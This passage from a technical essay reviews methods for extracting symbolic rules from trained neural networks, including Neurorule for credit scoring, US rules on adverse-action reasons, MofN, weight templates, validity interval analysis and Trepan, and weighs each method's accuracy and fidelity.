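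Neurorule needed only four to seven rules for each set of records. The rules correctly classified about 77% of new German cases and about 72% and 74% of the Benelux cases, all within a percentage point of the accuracy of the networks they came from. A standard tree learner trained directly on the records was less accurate and produced much bigger trees, with dozens or even hundreds of leaves. Trepan's trees were also small, while Nefclass was less accurate. An earlier conference paper, *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction*, also found that Neurorule, Trepan and a related method called Neurolinear produced concise and accurate descriptions.

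About 70% of the German applicants were good risks, so a lender that approved everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. The network and its rules improved on that by only about seven percentage points. But a lender could get nearly all of the available improvement from rules short enough to print on one page. Baesens and colleagues also turned the rules into decision tables, which list the decision for each combination of conditions, so a loan officer could look up an applicant without working through the rules in turn.

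Rules also explain well why the network refused the applicant whose missed payment and nearly full card each seemed unimportant. The network's decisions about her and everyone like her amount to one rule: refuse if the applicant has a missed payment or a nearly full card. The rule leaves out her short time at the address because it never changes the decision. On an otherwise clean record, it lowers the score only to 90, which still passes. The rule correctly identifies both attributes as reasons and shows the applicant that she has to fix both, which neither column of points makes clear.

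This works because the rule matches the network perfectly. If a lender used a network to make decisions but took the reasons from imperfect rules, some notices would be wrong. This could happen even when the rules are about as accurate as the network, since two models can be right equally often while refusing different people. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) similarly argues that proxy models, which lenders fit to a network to explain it, can give reasons that mislead consumers. The paper favours NeuroDecision, which the credit bureau Equifax developed, a kind of network whose reasons come directly from the model that produces the score.

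NeuroDecision networks can avoid some illogical reasons, because Equifax constrains them so that improving an attribute never lowers the score. But the constraint doesn't remove the problem with baselines. The invented network above satisfies the constraint, since fixing any of the three problems always raises the applicant's score, but the ranking still reverses.

A lender could avoid the mismatch by discarding the network after extraction and using the rules to make its decisions. It could then state in the notice which conditions led to the refusal. Based on the figures from Baesens and colleagues, this would have reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point.

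### The rule in 2026

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that lenders that used complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, a lender cannot excuse a failure to comply by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In the second, issued in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from the regulation's sample forms when it did not reflect the actual reason.

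Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, as part of a withdrawal of 67 guidance documents, and they were still on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list in June 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau cited its new policy of not issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' contents or conclusions. The bureau also planned to review whether to bring some of them back.

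The duty to give reasons remained after the circulars interpreting it were withdrawn. In August 2026 the CFPB's official commentary still required lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons for a refusal, with no exception for complicated models. It still described the same two ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system, both of which require a separate score for each factor.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act now also requires lenders that use a credit score in a refusal to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the separate duty to explain the refusal. Here the order does matter, because the definition quoted in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* requires the factors "in the order of their importance based on their effect on the credit score". The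 definition does not specify the baseline from which to measure that effect.

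## Reading rules from the weights of individual units

Neurorule, which produced the short credit rules, is a decompositional method. The argument for such methods is that one or two rules can often describe a single unit, even if the network as a whole is hard to understand.

The units' rules can be combined into a description of the whole network only if every hidden unit is always nearly on or nearly off. A unit with an activation of 0.97 passes on nearly all of its outgoing weight, and one at 0.03 passes on almost none, but one at 0.5 passes on half and can't be described as either on or off. Most of these methods therefore assume that units in a trained network don't take intermediate values. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, considered this a mild assumption because the logistic function can be made steeper until it is almost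 a step. Their earlier conference paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that the trained networks they examined did behave this way, but those networks were of a special kind, built from rules in the first place.

### Searching one unit at a time

If units are either on or off, extracting a rule means finding a set of conditions that keeps a unit's total above 0 whatever the values of its other inputs. Fu searched for such rules in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991), and so did Stephen Gallant. Gallant had earlier built a network-based expert system that justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although it stored none.

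Craven explains that the weights make this search much smaller than a search over the whole network. The first reduction comes from the sign of each weight. Across a whole network, an input may raise the output in some cases and lower it in others, so a rule might require the input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. With five inputs, that makes 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. In a single unit, an input with a positive weight can only raise the output, so no rule for "yes" needs it to be off. Likewise, no such rule needs an input with a negative weight to be on. That leaves two options per input and 2⁵ = 32 possible rules.

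The search can skip more combinations by trying the largest weights first. The five-input unit from earlier has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. With no conditions, its lowest possible total is −13. Requiring x1 raises that minimum by 6, while requiring x2, x3 or "not x5" raises it by 4 each. Since x1 alone raises the minimum only to −7, no single condition can be enough, and the search doesn't need to test the other four. The best pair raises it only to −3, which rules out all ten pairs. The search then finds the three valid rules among the sets of three conditions.

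Fu's KT algorithm looked for disconfirming rules, which give the conditions for a unit to be off, as well as confirming ones. Fu reported using it successfully to detect wind shear from infrared sensors. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so Fu and Gallant both capped the number of conditions in a rule. But the cap is hard to choose in advance. For one of their DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik found that even the smallest safe cap could mean examining more than 100,000 sets of conditions.

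Towell and Shavlik wrote a baseline search called SUBSET, which limits the number of sets it collects instead of the length of the rules. For each unit, it finds sets of positive inputs that are enough to switch the unit on. It then looks for combinations of negative inputs that would switch the unit off again, and writes rules that require a positive set and exclude those negative combinations. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the resulting rules each covered one combination of an m-of-n condition, so they designed an algorithm, MofN, that looks for such conditions directly.

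### Knowledge-based networks and the MofN algorithm

MofN was the last step in a process for improving existing rules. Experts' rules are often roughly right but too rigid, and Towell and Shavlik wanted to correct them with examples. They wrote the rules into a network, trained it on the examples, and then used MofN to extract the corrected rules.

A program called KBANN writes an expert's rules into a network. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a link into that unit, with a weight of about 4 if the condition must hold and about −4 if it must not. The rule "A if B and C and D" can be reproduced with three links of weight 4 and a bias of −10, since the unit's total input is 2 when all three conditions hold and −2 when two do. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN adds units so that any of the rules can switch it on. It also adds links with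 weights near 0 from other features, in case the expert overlooked something.

Backpropagation then adjusts the weights and biases to fit the examples. If training moved the bias of A from −10 to −6, for instance, any two of the three conditions would be enough, and the rule would become "2 of {B, C, D}". A network can make such a change in small steps, while a program that edits rules directly has to make it all at once. Towell and Shavlik thought this might be one reason their method worked well.

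Starting from rules also gives the hidden units names. The unit for C starts out representing C, and Towell and Shavlik assumed that it would still roughly do so after training. In the networks they examined, the units' meanings were usually quite stable.

Craven illustrates MofN with a single output unit that has five inputs and a bias of −4.5. Suppose that training has left its weights at 7.0, 7.2, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The algorithm then takes six steps:

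1. It groups similar weights by repeatedly merging the two closest groups, until no two are closer than 0.25. Here that gives a group of two and a group of three.
2. It replaces each weight with its group's average, so the weights become 7.1, 7.1, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5.
3. It drops groups that cannot matter. Both groups matter here.
4. It freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, with a steeper activation function, to make up for the changes so far. This example needs no correction.
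5. It writes the unit as a weighted rule: "yes" if 7.1 times the number of {x1, x2} that are on, plus 2.5 times the number of {x3, x4, x5} that are on, exceeds 4.5.
6. It removes the numbers where it can. One input from the first group is enough (7.1), and so are two from the second (5.0), but one from the second is not (2.5).

The result is two rules, "yes if 1 of {x1, x2}" and "yes if 2 of {x3, x4, x5}". Together they match the averaged unit on all 32 inputs. Expressing the same function with conjunctive rules would take five rules.

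The third step does much of the simplifying in a large network. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. One large link and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large links alone add up to 12.2. If the threshold is between those figures, the small links can never change the answer, so the algorithm drops them and the rule becomes 2 of 3.

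MofN also uses a less rigorous test, in which it runs the training examples through the network, sets each group's contribution to zero in turn, and drops any group whose removal never switches the unit on or off. This shortens the rules, but a group that never mattered in training could still matter for an unfamiliar case. An engineer who wanted to know what a network would do outside its training data, as in the certification problem, could not rely on the shortened rules.

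### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested the process on two problems from molecular biology. In the first, the network had to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where an enzyme binds to start reading a gene. There were 106 examples of 57 bases each, and half were promoters. With four input units per base, the network had 228 inputs. The biologists' rules required matches at two binding sites and a suitable twist in the DNA between them. They were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters. No position has the same base in every promoter, and even in the core of one binding site each expected base is present only about 85% of the time.

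The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the parts it cuts out. The researchers used 1,000 examples from a set of 3,190. They also used 21 rules from textbooks, which classified 61% of the examples correctly.

They compared MofN with SUBSET and three methods that did not use networks. C4.5, a standard tree learner, ignored the biologists' rules and turned its trees into rules of its own. LINUS gave C4.5 the conclusions of the biologists' rules as extra inputs, and EITHER edited the rules directly. (The figures for EITHER came from its developer's thesis, and it could not handle the splice-junction rules at all.)

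On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate on new cases than those of all four rivals, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. Alexander and Mozer, who developed a rival method, reported Towell and Shavlik's accuracy on this problem as 93 to 96%. On splice junctions, there was no reliable difference between MofN's rules, the networks, C4.5 and LINUS, and SUBSET did much worse. An ordinary tree learner such as C4.5 would therefore have done as well on splice junctions with less trouble.

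MofN's rules had high fidelity, agreeing with the networks on about 99% of promoter examples and 93% of splice-junction examples, compared with roughly 87% on both for SUBSET. These figures come from the examples used to train the networks. But MofN's rules repeated only 31% of the networks' errors on splice junctions and 10% on promoters. Leaving out errors is useful when the goal is accurate rules about DNA, but anyone who reads the rules to find a network's mistakes, as the pneumonia team did, will miss most of them.

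SUBSET's rule sets were very large, with 322 rules and 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules and 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the biologists had started with, and about as many conditions. It extracted nine rules from one promoter network with about 3,000 links. Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky", which seems fair because five of the nine still contained weighted sums. MofN leaves a rule in that form if rewriting it without the numbers would take more than five simpler rules.

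The biologists could still see from the nine rules that the network had learned to ignore the conditions about the twist in the DNA. EITHER, using a different method, had also learned to ignore them. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that bases outside the two binding sites mattered less than the twist hypothesis suggested.

They also ran a more controlled test on two artificial problems, for which they knew the correct rules and could deliberately damage them. Each problem has 432 possible cases described by six features. In the harder one, the answer is "yes" when exactly two of the six features have a particular value. MofN needed fewer training examples than the network in all but one of the conditions they plotted, probably because dropping weak links removed chance patterns that the network had picked up. But with 7 of the 15 damaged rule sets for the harder problem, the network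 could not learn its training examples. An ordinary network starting from random weights learned the same problem reliably from 47% of the cases, so starting from slightly wrong rules could be worse than starting without any.

### Weight templates and clustered activations

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer objected to the weighted sums that remained in MofN's rules. They doubted that such rules were completely symbolic and said that people might find them hard to reason about. Their own method, which built on work by McMillan, looks for the m-of-n rule nearest to a unit's weights, at some loss of accuracy.

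A template is the set of weights that a unit would have if it followed an m-of-n rule exactly. When inputs are coded as +1 for on and −1 for off, each of the n inputs in the rule has a weight of p, or −p if the rule negates it. The other weights are 0, and the bias is (1 + n − 2m)p. For the rule "2 of {x1, x2, not x3}" in a unit with four inputs, the template has weights p, p, −p and 0 and a bias of 0.

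Suppose that the unit's real weights are 4.8, 5.3, −4.9 and 0.4, with a bias of 0.2. The template is closest to these weights when p is 5.0, the average size of the three large weights. The remaining squared distance is less than half a percent of the squared length of the weight vector, so the rule fits very closely. A large remainder would suggest that the unit does not follow any m-of-n rule. A small p would also be a warning sign, because the unit's output would then often be between on and off.

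A unit with k inputs has 2k·3ᵏ⁻¹ possible templates, or more than 46 billion for 20 inputs, which is too many to try. But for any m and n, the best template always uses the n weights of largest magnitude, with their existing signs. The sign of the bias rules out about half of the remaining combinations. That leaves 110 templates for 20 inputs, and this count grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. An extended version that allows an extra "and" or "or" around the m-of-n condition needs 1,250 templates.

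The extracted rules were very short. For promoters, Alexander and Mozer give a single rule that requires 5 of 13 named bases. Their extracted rules were right on 87.6% of new promoter cases, against 94.2% for the networks. Towell and Shavlik's higher figures are not strictly comparable, because their networks started from the biologists' rules. On two other problems, predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes and diagnosing breast tumours, the rules' accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the networks'.

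Templates still assume that units are either on or off, an assumption that Neurorule relaxes. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) wanted to use networks to find patterns in large databases. People had thought networks unsuitable for this, partly because their knowledge was not in the form of rules. Neurorule trains a network with a penalty that pushes weights towards 0, which makes the unimportant connections easier to spot, and then prunes the network. It then sorts each hidden unit's activations into clusters, which replace "on" and "off". A unit may have three or four clusters.

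For example, a hidden unit might keep only two inputs after pruning, each with a weight of 3, and have a bias of −3. Its activation is about 0.05 if neither input is on, 0.5 if one is, and 0.95 if both are. Treating the unit as a switch would classify the middle case as either on or off. With three clusters, the method can separate all three cases and describe each exactly.

Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, found that their rules were comparable to decision trees in accuracy, number and conditions per rule. This result depends on pruning, because a hidden unit with many inputs needs long rules. For each unit that still had many inputs after pruning, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trained a small new network to predict which cluster the unit's activation falls into. The method then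 prunes that network and repeats the process until every hidden unit has only a few inputs.

Rules extracted by clustering can be much less accurate than the network, as an outside test showed. In *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks in Data Mining Applications*, Hruschka and Ebecken (1998) applied a modified version of the method to three sets of records. On iris flowers, the rules were nearly as accurate as the network. On diabetes records, a network with eight hidden units classified about 83% of test cases correctly, but the rules only 41%. Answering "no diabetes" for everybody would have scored 65%. Hruschka and Ebecken attributed the poor result to distributed representation, because the activations did not form separate clusters for the two diagnoses. When they ran a tree learner on the activations of a smaller network, the resulting rules were right 76% of the time.

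This is a poor test of Neurorule itself, because Hruschka and Ebecken describe no pruning of connections and each of their hidden units combined up to five measurements. But it suggests that the original method depended heavily on pruning the network before extracting rules from it.

### Special training and unnamed units

Nearly all of these methods require the network to be prepared for rule extraction. MofN needed expert rules to start from, Fu steepened the activation function, and Setiono and Liu pruned the network. Blasig constrained the network most, training it so that every weight moved towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3. Each unit then translates directly into one rule. For example, a unit with weights of 6 and a bias of −9 turns on when any two of its inputs are on.

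Craven objected that this avoids the question. If an ordinary network predicts a disease best, a method that can only read specially trained networks will explain a different network, which may have learned something else and may predict less well. Craven also disputed the assumptions about ordinary networks, because hidden units often use intermediate activations and a large network may spread a few useful features over many units. A method that describes each unit separately will then produce more rules as the network grows, even if the function it computes is no more complicated.

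One can reply that training for readability may cost very little accuracy. The best evidence among these studies comes from Craven himself, who had tried to free MofN from its dependence on expert rules. He used soft weight-sharing, which Nowlan and Hinton had invented to make networks more accurate. It adds a penalty to the training error that is low when the weights lie close to a few shared values. Formally, training minimises

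C = λE − Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ)

where E is the usual error and λ sets its importance relative to the penalty. Each pⱼ is a bell curve over possible weights, and πⱼ is the share of weights it is meant to cover. Every weight feels a pull towards the centres of the curves near it, and training moves the centres as well. Craven gave each unit five curves of its own, so that its incoming weights would form the groups that MofN needs.

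Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, first reported that this worked on networks with no expert rules in them. Craven's thesis gives these averages for the promoter problem and for NETtalk, a problem about pronouncing English words:

| | NETtalk: accuracy | Rules | Conditions | Promoters: accuracy | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
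| Network | 87.0% | – | – | 92.1% | – | – |
| MofN rules | 83.0% | 17.5 | 661.9 | 88.9% | 8.2 | 119.6 |
| C4.5 rules | 79.9% | 233.5 | 466.5 | 86.5% | 23.2 | 47.3 |

The extracted rules were more accurate than C4.5's on both problems, but on NETtalk they were four percentage points less accurate than the network. There were few rules, but they were very long. A NETtalk rule had about 38 conditions on average, whereas the developers of MYCIN had found that a rule became unwieldy after about six.

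Craven then repeated the extraction on networks trained without soft weight-sharing. On promoters, to his surprise, it made essentially no difference. On NETtalk, the rules were just as accurate (83.1% against 83.0%) but had 724.5 conditions on average instead of 616.1. (The thesis elsewhere gives the second figure as 661.9, as in the table above, which would make the saving smaller.)

The special training did not make the rules less accurate, but it had little benefit. The more useful finding may be that MofN worked on ordinary networks, since Towell had reported in 1991 that it did not extract small, accurate sets of rules from them. Part of Craven's objection about special training was therefore too strong for this method, at least on two problems.

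Soft weight-sharing still leaves the hidden units without names. In a knowledge-based network, a rule about "minus 35" refers to a binding site that any molecular biologist would recognise. In an ordinary network, the same algorithm produces a rule about hidden unit 7, and another that switches that unit on when enough of some forty letters are in the right places. A reader can follow both rules without knowing what hidden unit 7 stands for.

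## Testing candidate rules against the whole network

Global methods, as Craven calls them, propose a rule that relates the inputs directly to the output, then check whether it holds for the complete network. The hidden units don't have to be nearly on or off, or have a recognizable meaning, because the rule doesn't mention them. Such a rule is also more useful than one about hidden unit 7 to a doctor who wants to know which symptoms led to a diagnosis.

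Checking a rule is hard, though. In a network with 30 on-off inputs, a rule with three conditions must hold for every setting of the other 27 inputs, or about 134 million cases.

### Saito and Nakano's medical network

Saito and Nakano made one of the first attempts in *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model* (1988). They trained a network on only 300 patients and reported that it diagnosed almost as well as a symbolic expert system. They compared the knowledge they extracted from the network with doctors' knowledge, and proposed using extracted rules in a confirmation process. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano linked inputs directly to outputs because they had no expert rules from which to name the hidden units.

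With three options for each input, a network with 30 inputs allows 3³⁰ rules, or about 200 trillion. Saito and Nakano's program tried shorter rules first, and separately capped the number of inputs a rule could require to be on and the number it could require to be off. A limit of four conditions in total would leave 472,761 candidates for 30 inputs. The program also skipped any combination of conditions that no patient in the training data had shown. Even with a limit of four conditions, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs.

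Craven describes how the program tested a candidate rule by running the network twice. In the first run, it switched on the inputs that the rule required to be on and left all the others off. In the second, it also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be off. The program accepted the rule if the network gave the diagnosis in the first run but not in the second.

Two runs can't cover all the cases, and Craven gives an example of a false rule that might get through. Suppose the correct rule is "yes if x1 and not x2 and not x3 and not x4", but the program allows only two negated conditions. A single unit with weights of 6, −4, −4 and −4 and a bias of −3 follows this rule. The program tries the candidate "yes if x1 and not x2 and not x3":

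| Inputs that are on | Unit's total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (first run) | 3 | yes |
| x1, x2 and x3 (second run) | −5 | no |
| x1 and x4 (never tried) | −1 | no |

The candidate passes, although a patient with x1 and x4 satisfies it and the network outputs "no" for that patient. Craven attributes this to the program's limit on negated conditions, which does prevent it from considering the correct rule. But raising the limit alone would not remove the false rule. As Craven describes the test, that rule would still pass because x4 is off in both runs.

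### Gallant's interval test

Gallant used a similar search with a stricter test. His program fixes the inputs in the rule and lets each of the others take any value from 0 to 1. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible activation of each hidden unit, and uses those intervals to calculate the lowest and highest possible output. It accepts the rule only if the whole output interval is on the right side of the cut-off. For the false rule above, x4 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the unit's total could range from −1 to 3, and the program rejects the rule.

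Every rule that passes is valid, because the network's output can't fall outside the calculated interval. But the interval is often much wider than the range of outputs the network can produce, so the test also rejects some valid rules. Craven explains that this happens because the test treats the hidden units as independent of one another.

Suppose a network has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, which for simplicity are linear, with activations of x and 1 − x. The output is their sum, which is always 1. A program tests whether the output is at least 0.5. Each hidden unit can take any value from 0 to 1, so the program calculates an output interval of 0 to 2, and the test fails. But an output of 0 would require both hidden units to be 0, which is impossible because their activations always sum to 1.

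Narrower rules would pass. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is at least 0 and the second at least 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5. The same calculation works for x between 0.5 and 1. The program would therefore need two rules to express a fact that holds without any conditions. If a rule confines x to a range of width w, the lowest calculated output is 1 − w, so confirming that the output is at least 0.9 would take ten rules.

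People who work with intervals call this the dependency effect, and it did not go away with better computers. *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) lists it as one of the two major drawbacks of interval analysis, along with heavy computation.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun developed a stronger test, validity interval analysis (VIA), which works by contradiction. To prove a rule, the test starts by assuming that the rule's conditions hold but the network's output contradicts the rule. It then checks whether any activations are consistent with both assumptions. If there are none, the rule is valid.

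In the example, the program assumes that the output is below 0.5. Neither hidden unit can be negative, so both must be below 0.5. If the first is below 0.5, then x is below 0.5. If the second is below 0.5, then 1 − x is below 0.5, so x is above 0.5. Since x can't be both below and above 0.5, the rule is proved. Gallant's test misses this contradiction because it only calculates forwards, from inputs to output.

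Harder claims may take several passes. To prove that the output is above 0.9, the program assumes it is 0.9 or less. Each hidden unit can then be at most 0.9, which puts x between 0.1 and 0.9. Each hidden unit must therefore also be at least 0.1, so neither can exceed 0.8, and x must be between 0.2 and 0.8. Each further pass narrows the range by 0.1 at both ends, and the sixth pass produces a contradiction.

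Real networks have logistic units instead of linear ones, but the logistic function always rises, so the program can convert any interval of activations into an interval of totals. Because the totals in one layer are linear in the activations of the layer before, the program can use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear limits. It tightens the bounds one at a time, working forwards and backwards through the layers. The process converges because the intervals can only shrink or stay the same.

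Linear programming also lets VIA test more kinds of rules. For example, the m-of-n condition "at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}" is the linear constraint x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2. VIA can also test rules about when one output unit is more active than all the others.

VIA only tests rules, so something else has to propose them. Thrun describes a search that starts with the rules "everything is in the class" and "nothing is in the class", and splits any rule VIA cannot prove into narrower ones. Another search starts with a single case, which is trivially a valid rule about itself, and widens its ranges as long as VIA can prove the resulting rule. Thrun also suggests taking candidates from a decision tree trained on the same data as the network.

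### The robot arm

Thrun tried the second search on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The network had learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip fairly accurately from the joint angles. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table it stood on and damage it, so Thrun wanted rules for which combinations were safe. The network's five hidden units had graded activations and a distributed representation, which would have made it difficult to extract rules unit by unit.

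Whenever a random combination of angles fell outside all the existing rules, the program built a new rule around it. One rule began with an upper and a lower limit on each joint, ten limits in all, and the program removed eight. The resulting rule was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less. It covered 17.1% of all possible combinations.

Few rules were as broad as this, as Thrun's averages show:

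| Rules extracted | Average coverage of one rule | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(Thrun writes that 11 rules cover more than half of the space on average, which doesn't fit these figures.) The rules overlapped a great deal. Without overlap, the first ten would have covered about 98% of the space instead of 30%. The last 9,000 rules added only 23 percentage points. The boundary between safe and unsafe combinations is curved, and no finite number of rules with separate limits for each joint can fill the space right up to it.

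The combinations the rules don't cover are mostly those that bring the tip close to the table, where an operator most needs an answer. She could treat them all as unsafe and accept a smaller working range. That would also be reasonable for engineers certifying a network, since they would know exactly where the rules applied. But the proof shows only that the rules agree with the network, so if the network is wrong about the height of the tip, the rules will be wrong too.

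Thrun got much neater results on the MONK's problems, the artificial ones that Towell and Shavlik also used, where VIA recovered compact versions of the correct rules. Those problems are small and have short correct answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a large network.

### Valid rules that VIA misses

VIA still misses some valid rules, because it examines each layer separately and passes only intervals between them. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and three linear hidden units with activations of x1, x2 and 1 − (x1 + x2)/2. The output is the sum of the first two plus twice the third, which is always 2. To prove that the output is above 1, VIA assumes that it is 1 or less and looks for a contradiction. The third hidden unit can then be at most 0.5, so x1 and x2 must add up to at least 1. But either input can still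 be anything from 0 to 1 if the other is large enough, so none of the intervals shrinks any further. VIA stops without a proof because the intervals still allow all three hidden units to be 0, although no input produces that.

If the program splits the range of x1 at 0.5, it can prove the rule for each half. As with Gallant's test, the drawback is extra rules. Craven considered VIA perhaps the most general way of testing rules, since it requires only that each unit's activation rise or fall steadily with its total. He objected that it often produced overly specific rules and lacked an efficient search method. Each test also takes many runs of linear programming, and a search may need thousands of tests.

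A better program could not remove this difficulty entirely. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as valid only if it holds for every input, and checking that is computationally hard in general. A test that always finishes quickly will therefore probably leave some valid rules unproved.

The method in Maire's *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (1999) loses less information between layers. It works backwards from the output with unions of polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. Because a polyhedron can have sloping sides, it can record that two units must add up to a certain amount, which separate intervals cannot. Maire reported that the extracted rules could be made as faithful to the network as desired. They may be harder to read, however, because a sloping side is a condition on a weighted sum of inputs, the kind of condition that Alexander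 and Mozer disliked in MofN's rules.

### Where VIA fits in the three-way sorting

VIA fits poorly into the division between decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods. Later writers usually call it pedagogical because its rules relate inputs directly to outputs, but a pedagogical method is supposed to treat the network as a black box, and VIA needs every weight. It isn't decompositional because it never extracts a rule for a hidden unit, and it isn't eclectic in the usual sense because it doesn't learn from the network's answers to particular cases.

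The scheme conflates two questions: whether the rules describe single units or the whole network, and whether the method uses the weights. Many methods either use the weights to describe single units, as MofN does, or use only the network's outputs to describe the whole network, as Saito and Nakano's test does. But Gallant's interval test and VIA use the weights to describe the whole network. So does a method by Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia, which follows the signs of the weights along each path through the network to decide whether an input counts for or against a class.

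Writers also disagree about methods that seem easier to classify. *DeepRED*, a later paper on extracting rules from deep networks, lists VIA as pedagogical but MofN as eclectic, although MofN extracts its rules one unit at a time. Craven's simpler division into local and global methods avoids most of these disagreements because it depends only on what the rules describe.

DEDEC is probably the clearest example of an eclectic method, since two of the three people who proposed the sorting also worked on it. Diederich, Tickle and Orlowski (1996) presented it as a methodology for extracting rules from trained networks. An eclectic method can use the weights to rank the inputs by importance, then choose cases that mainly vary the important inputs and learn rules from the network's outputs.

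The ranking saves effort, because a program with 30 on-off inputs can't try all of the roughly one billion possible cases. But an input's weights can be a poor guide to its importance. In the network whose hidden units were x and 1 − x, the input x has a weight of 1 to one unit and −1 to the other, so it looks important, yet changing it never changes the output. Ranking an input too high only wastes cases. Ranking an important input too low is worse, because the program may then hardly vary it, and its rules will leave out a condition that matters. Saito and Nakano's test could accept a false rule in the same way, and learning from selected cases includes no proof like VIA's to catch the error.

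## Learning a decision tree from the network's answers

In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) did without proof and treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through candidate rules. The learner is given cases labelled with the network's answers and has to predict those answers for new cases. This approach takes advantage of the fact that a trained network classifies a made-up case almost instantly, so anybody who has the network can produce as many labelled examples as they like. In most learning problems labels are scarce, because a person has to supply each one, for example by diagnosing a patient.

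Their first program, from 1994, extracted conjunctive and m-of-n rules, and they reported that it was more efficient than the usual searches. But it still had to test rules using subset queries, one of several kinds of query that Angluin (1988) distinguished in *Queries and Concept Learning*. A subset query is a question about whether every case in some region belongs to a class. For a network, answering one is the same as checking that a rule is valid, which is hard when there are hidden units.

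Trepan, their next program, uses membership queries, which ask for the class of a single case. One run of the network answers each query. Trepan needs nothing else from the network, so it also works on other models that classify cases. (A trepan is a surgical saw for cutting into the skull. Craven added that the name also stands for "trees parroting networks".)

The other change was from rules to a decision tree. A set of rules can leave part of the input space uncovered, and the gaps become harder to find as the rules accumulate. Thrun's 10,000 rules for the robot arm still missed about 16% of the possible combinations. A tree covers every case from the start, even when it is a single leaf that gives the same answer for all of them. The program can then improve the tree one test at a time and stop before it becomes too big to read.

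### How Trepan grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik described the Trepan algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published in the proceedings of the 1995 NIPS conference, and Craven's thesis gives a more elaborate version. Trepan first runs the trained network on its training examples and replaces each recorded class with the network's answer. If a patient is recorded as having heart disease but the network classifies the patient as healthy, Trepan uses the label "healthy", because the tree is meant to describe the network rather than the disease.

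The algorithm then makes up new cases that resemble real ones. For an input with a few possible values, it counts how often each value occurs in the training data. For a measurement such as blood pressure, it puts a small bell curve over each recorded value and averages the curves. It makes up each case by drawing a value for each input separately from these estimates.

The new case must also satisfy the tests on the path to the node for which Trepan is generating it. Craven gives an example with an input x1 between 0 and 1 and an input x2 that is either on or off. Cases reach the node only if x1 is above 0.4 and at least one of two conditions holds: x1 is below 0.6, or x2 is on. Trepan first restricts x1 to values above 0.4. If all values are equally likely, the first condition then holds with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2. Trepan picks one condition to impose at random,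 in proportion to these probabilities, so it picks the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. If it picks the second, it sets x2 to on and draws x1 from the whole range between 0.4 and 1.

This procedure doesn't give quite the right mixture of cases, although Craven says it does. In this example, both conditions hold in 40% of the cases it generates, but the correct figure is 25%. Trepan could get the right mixture by drawing cases freely and discarding those that fail the tests, but this would be slow for a node that few cases reach.

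Decision trees commonly run short of examples as they grow, because every test divides those that remain. A learner that starts with 270 heart patients has about 17 at each node after four even splits, so chance can easily determine its next test. Trepan reduces this problem by adding made-up cases until each node has at least 1,000 cases in the published version, or 10,000 in the thesis.

To choose a test, Trepan first finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It measures this by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the answer. If the network says "yes" to half the cases at a node, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A test that sorts them into two equal groups, one 90% "yes" and the other 90% "no", reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. (The published version uses a variant, the gain ratio.)

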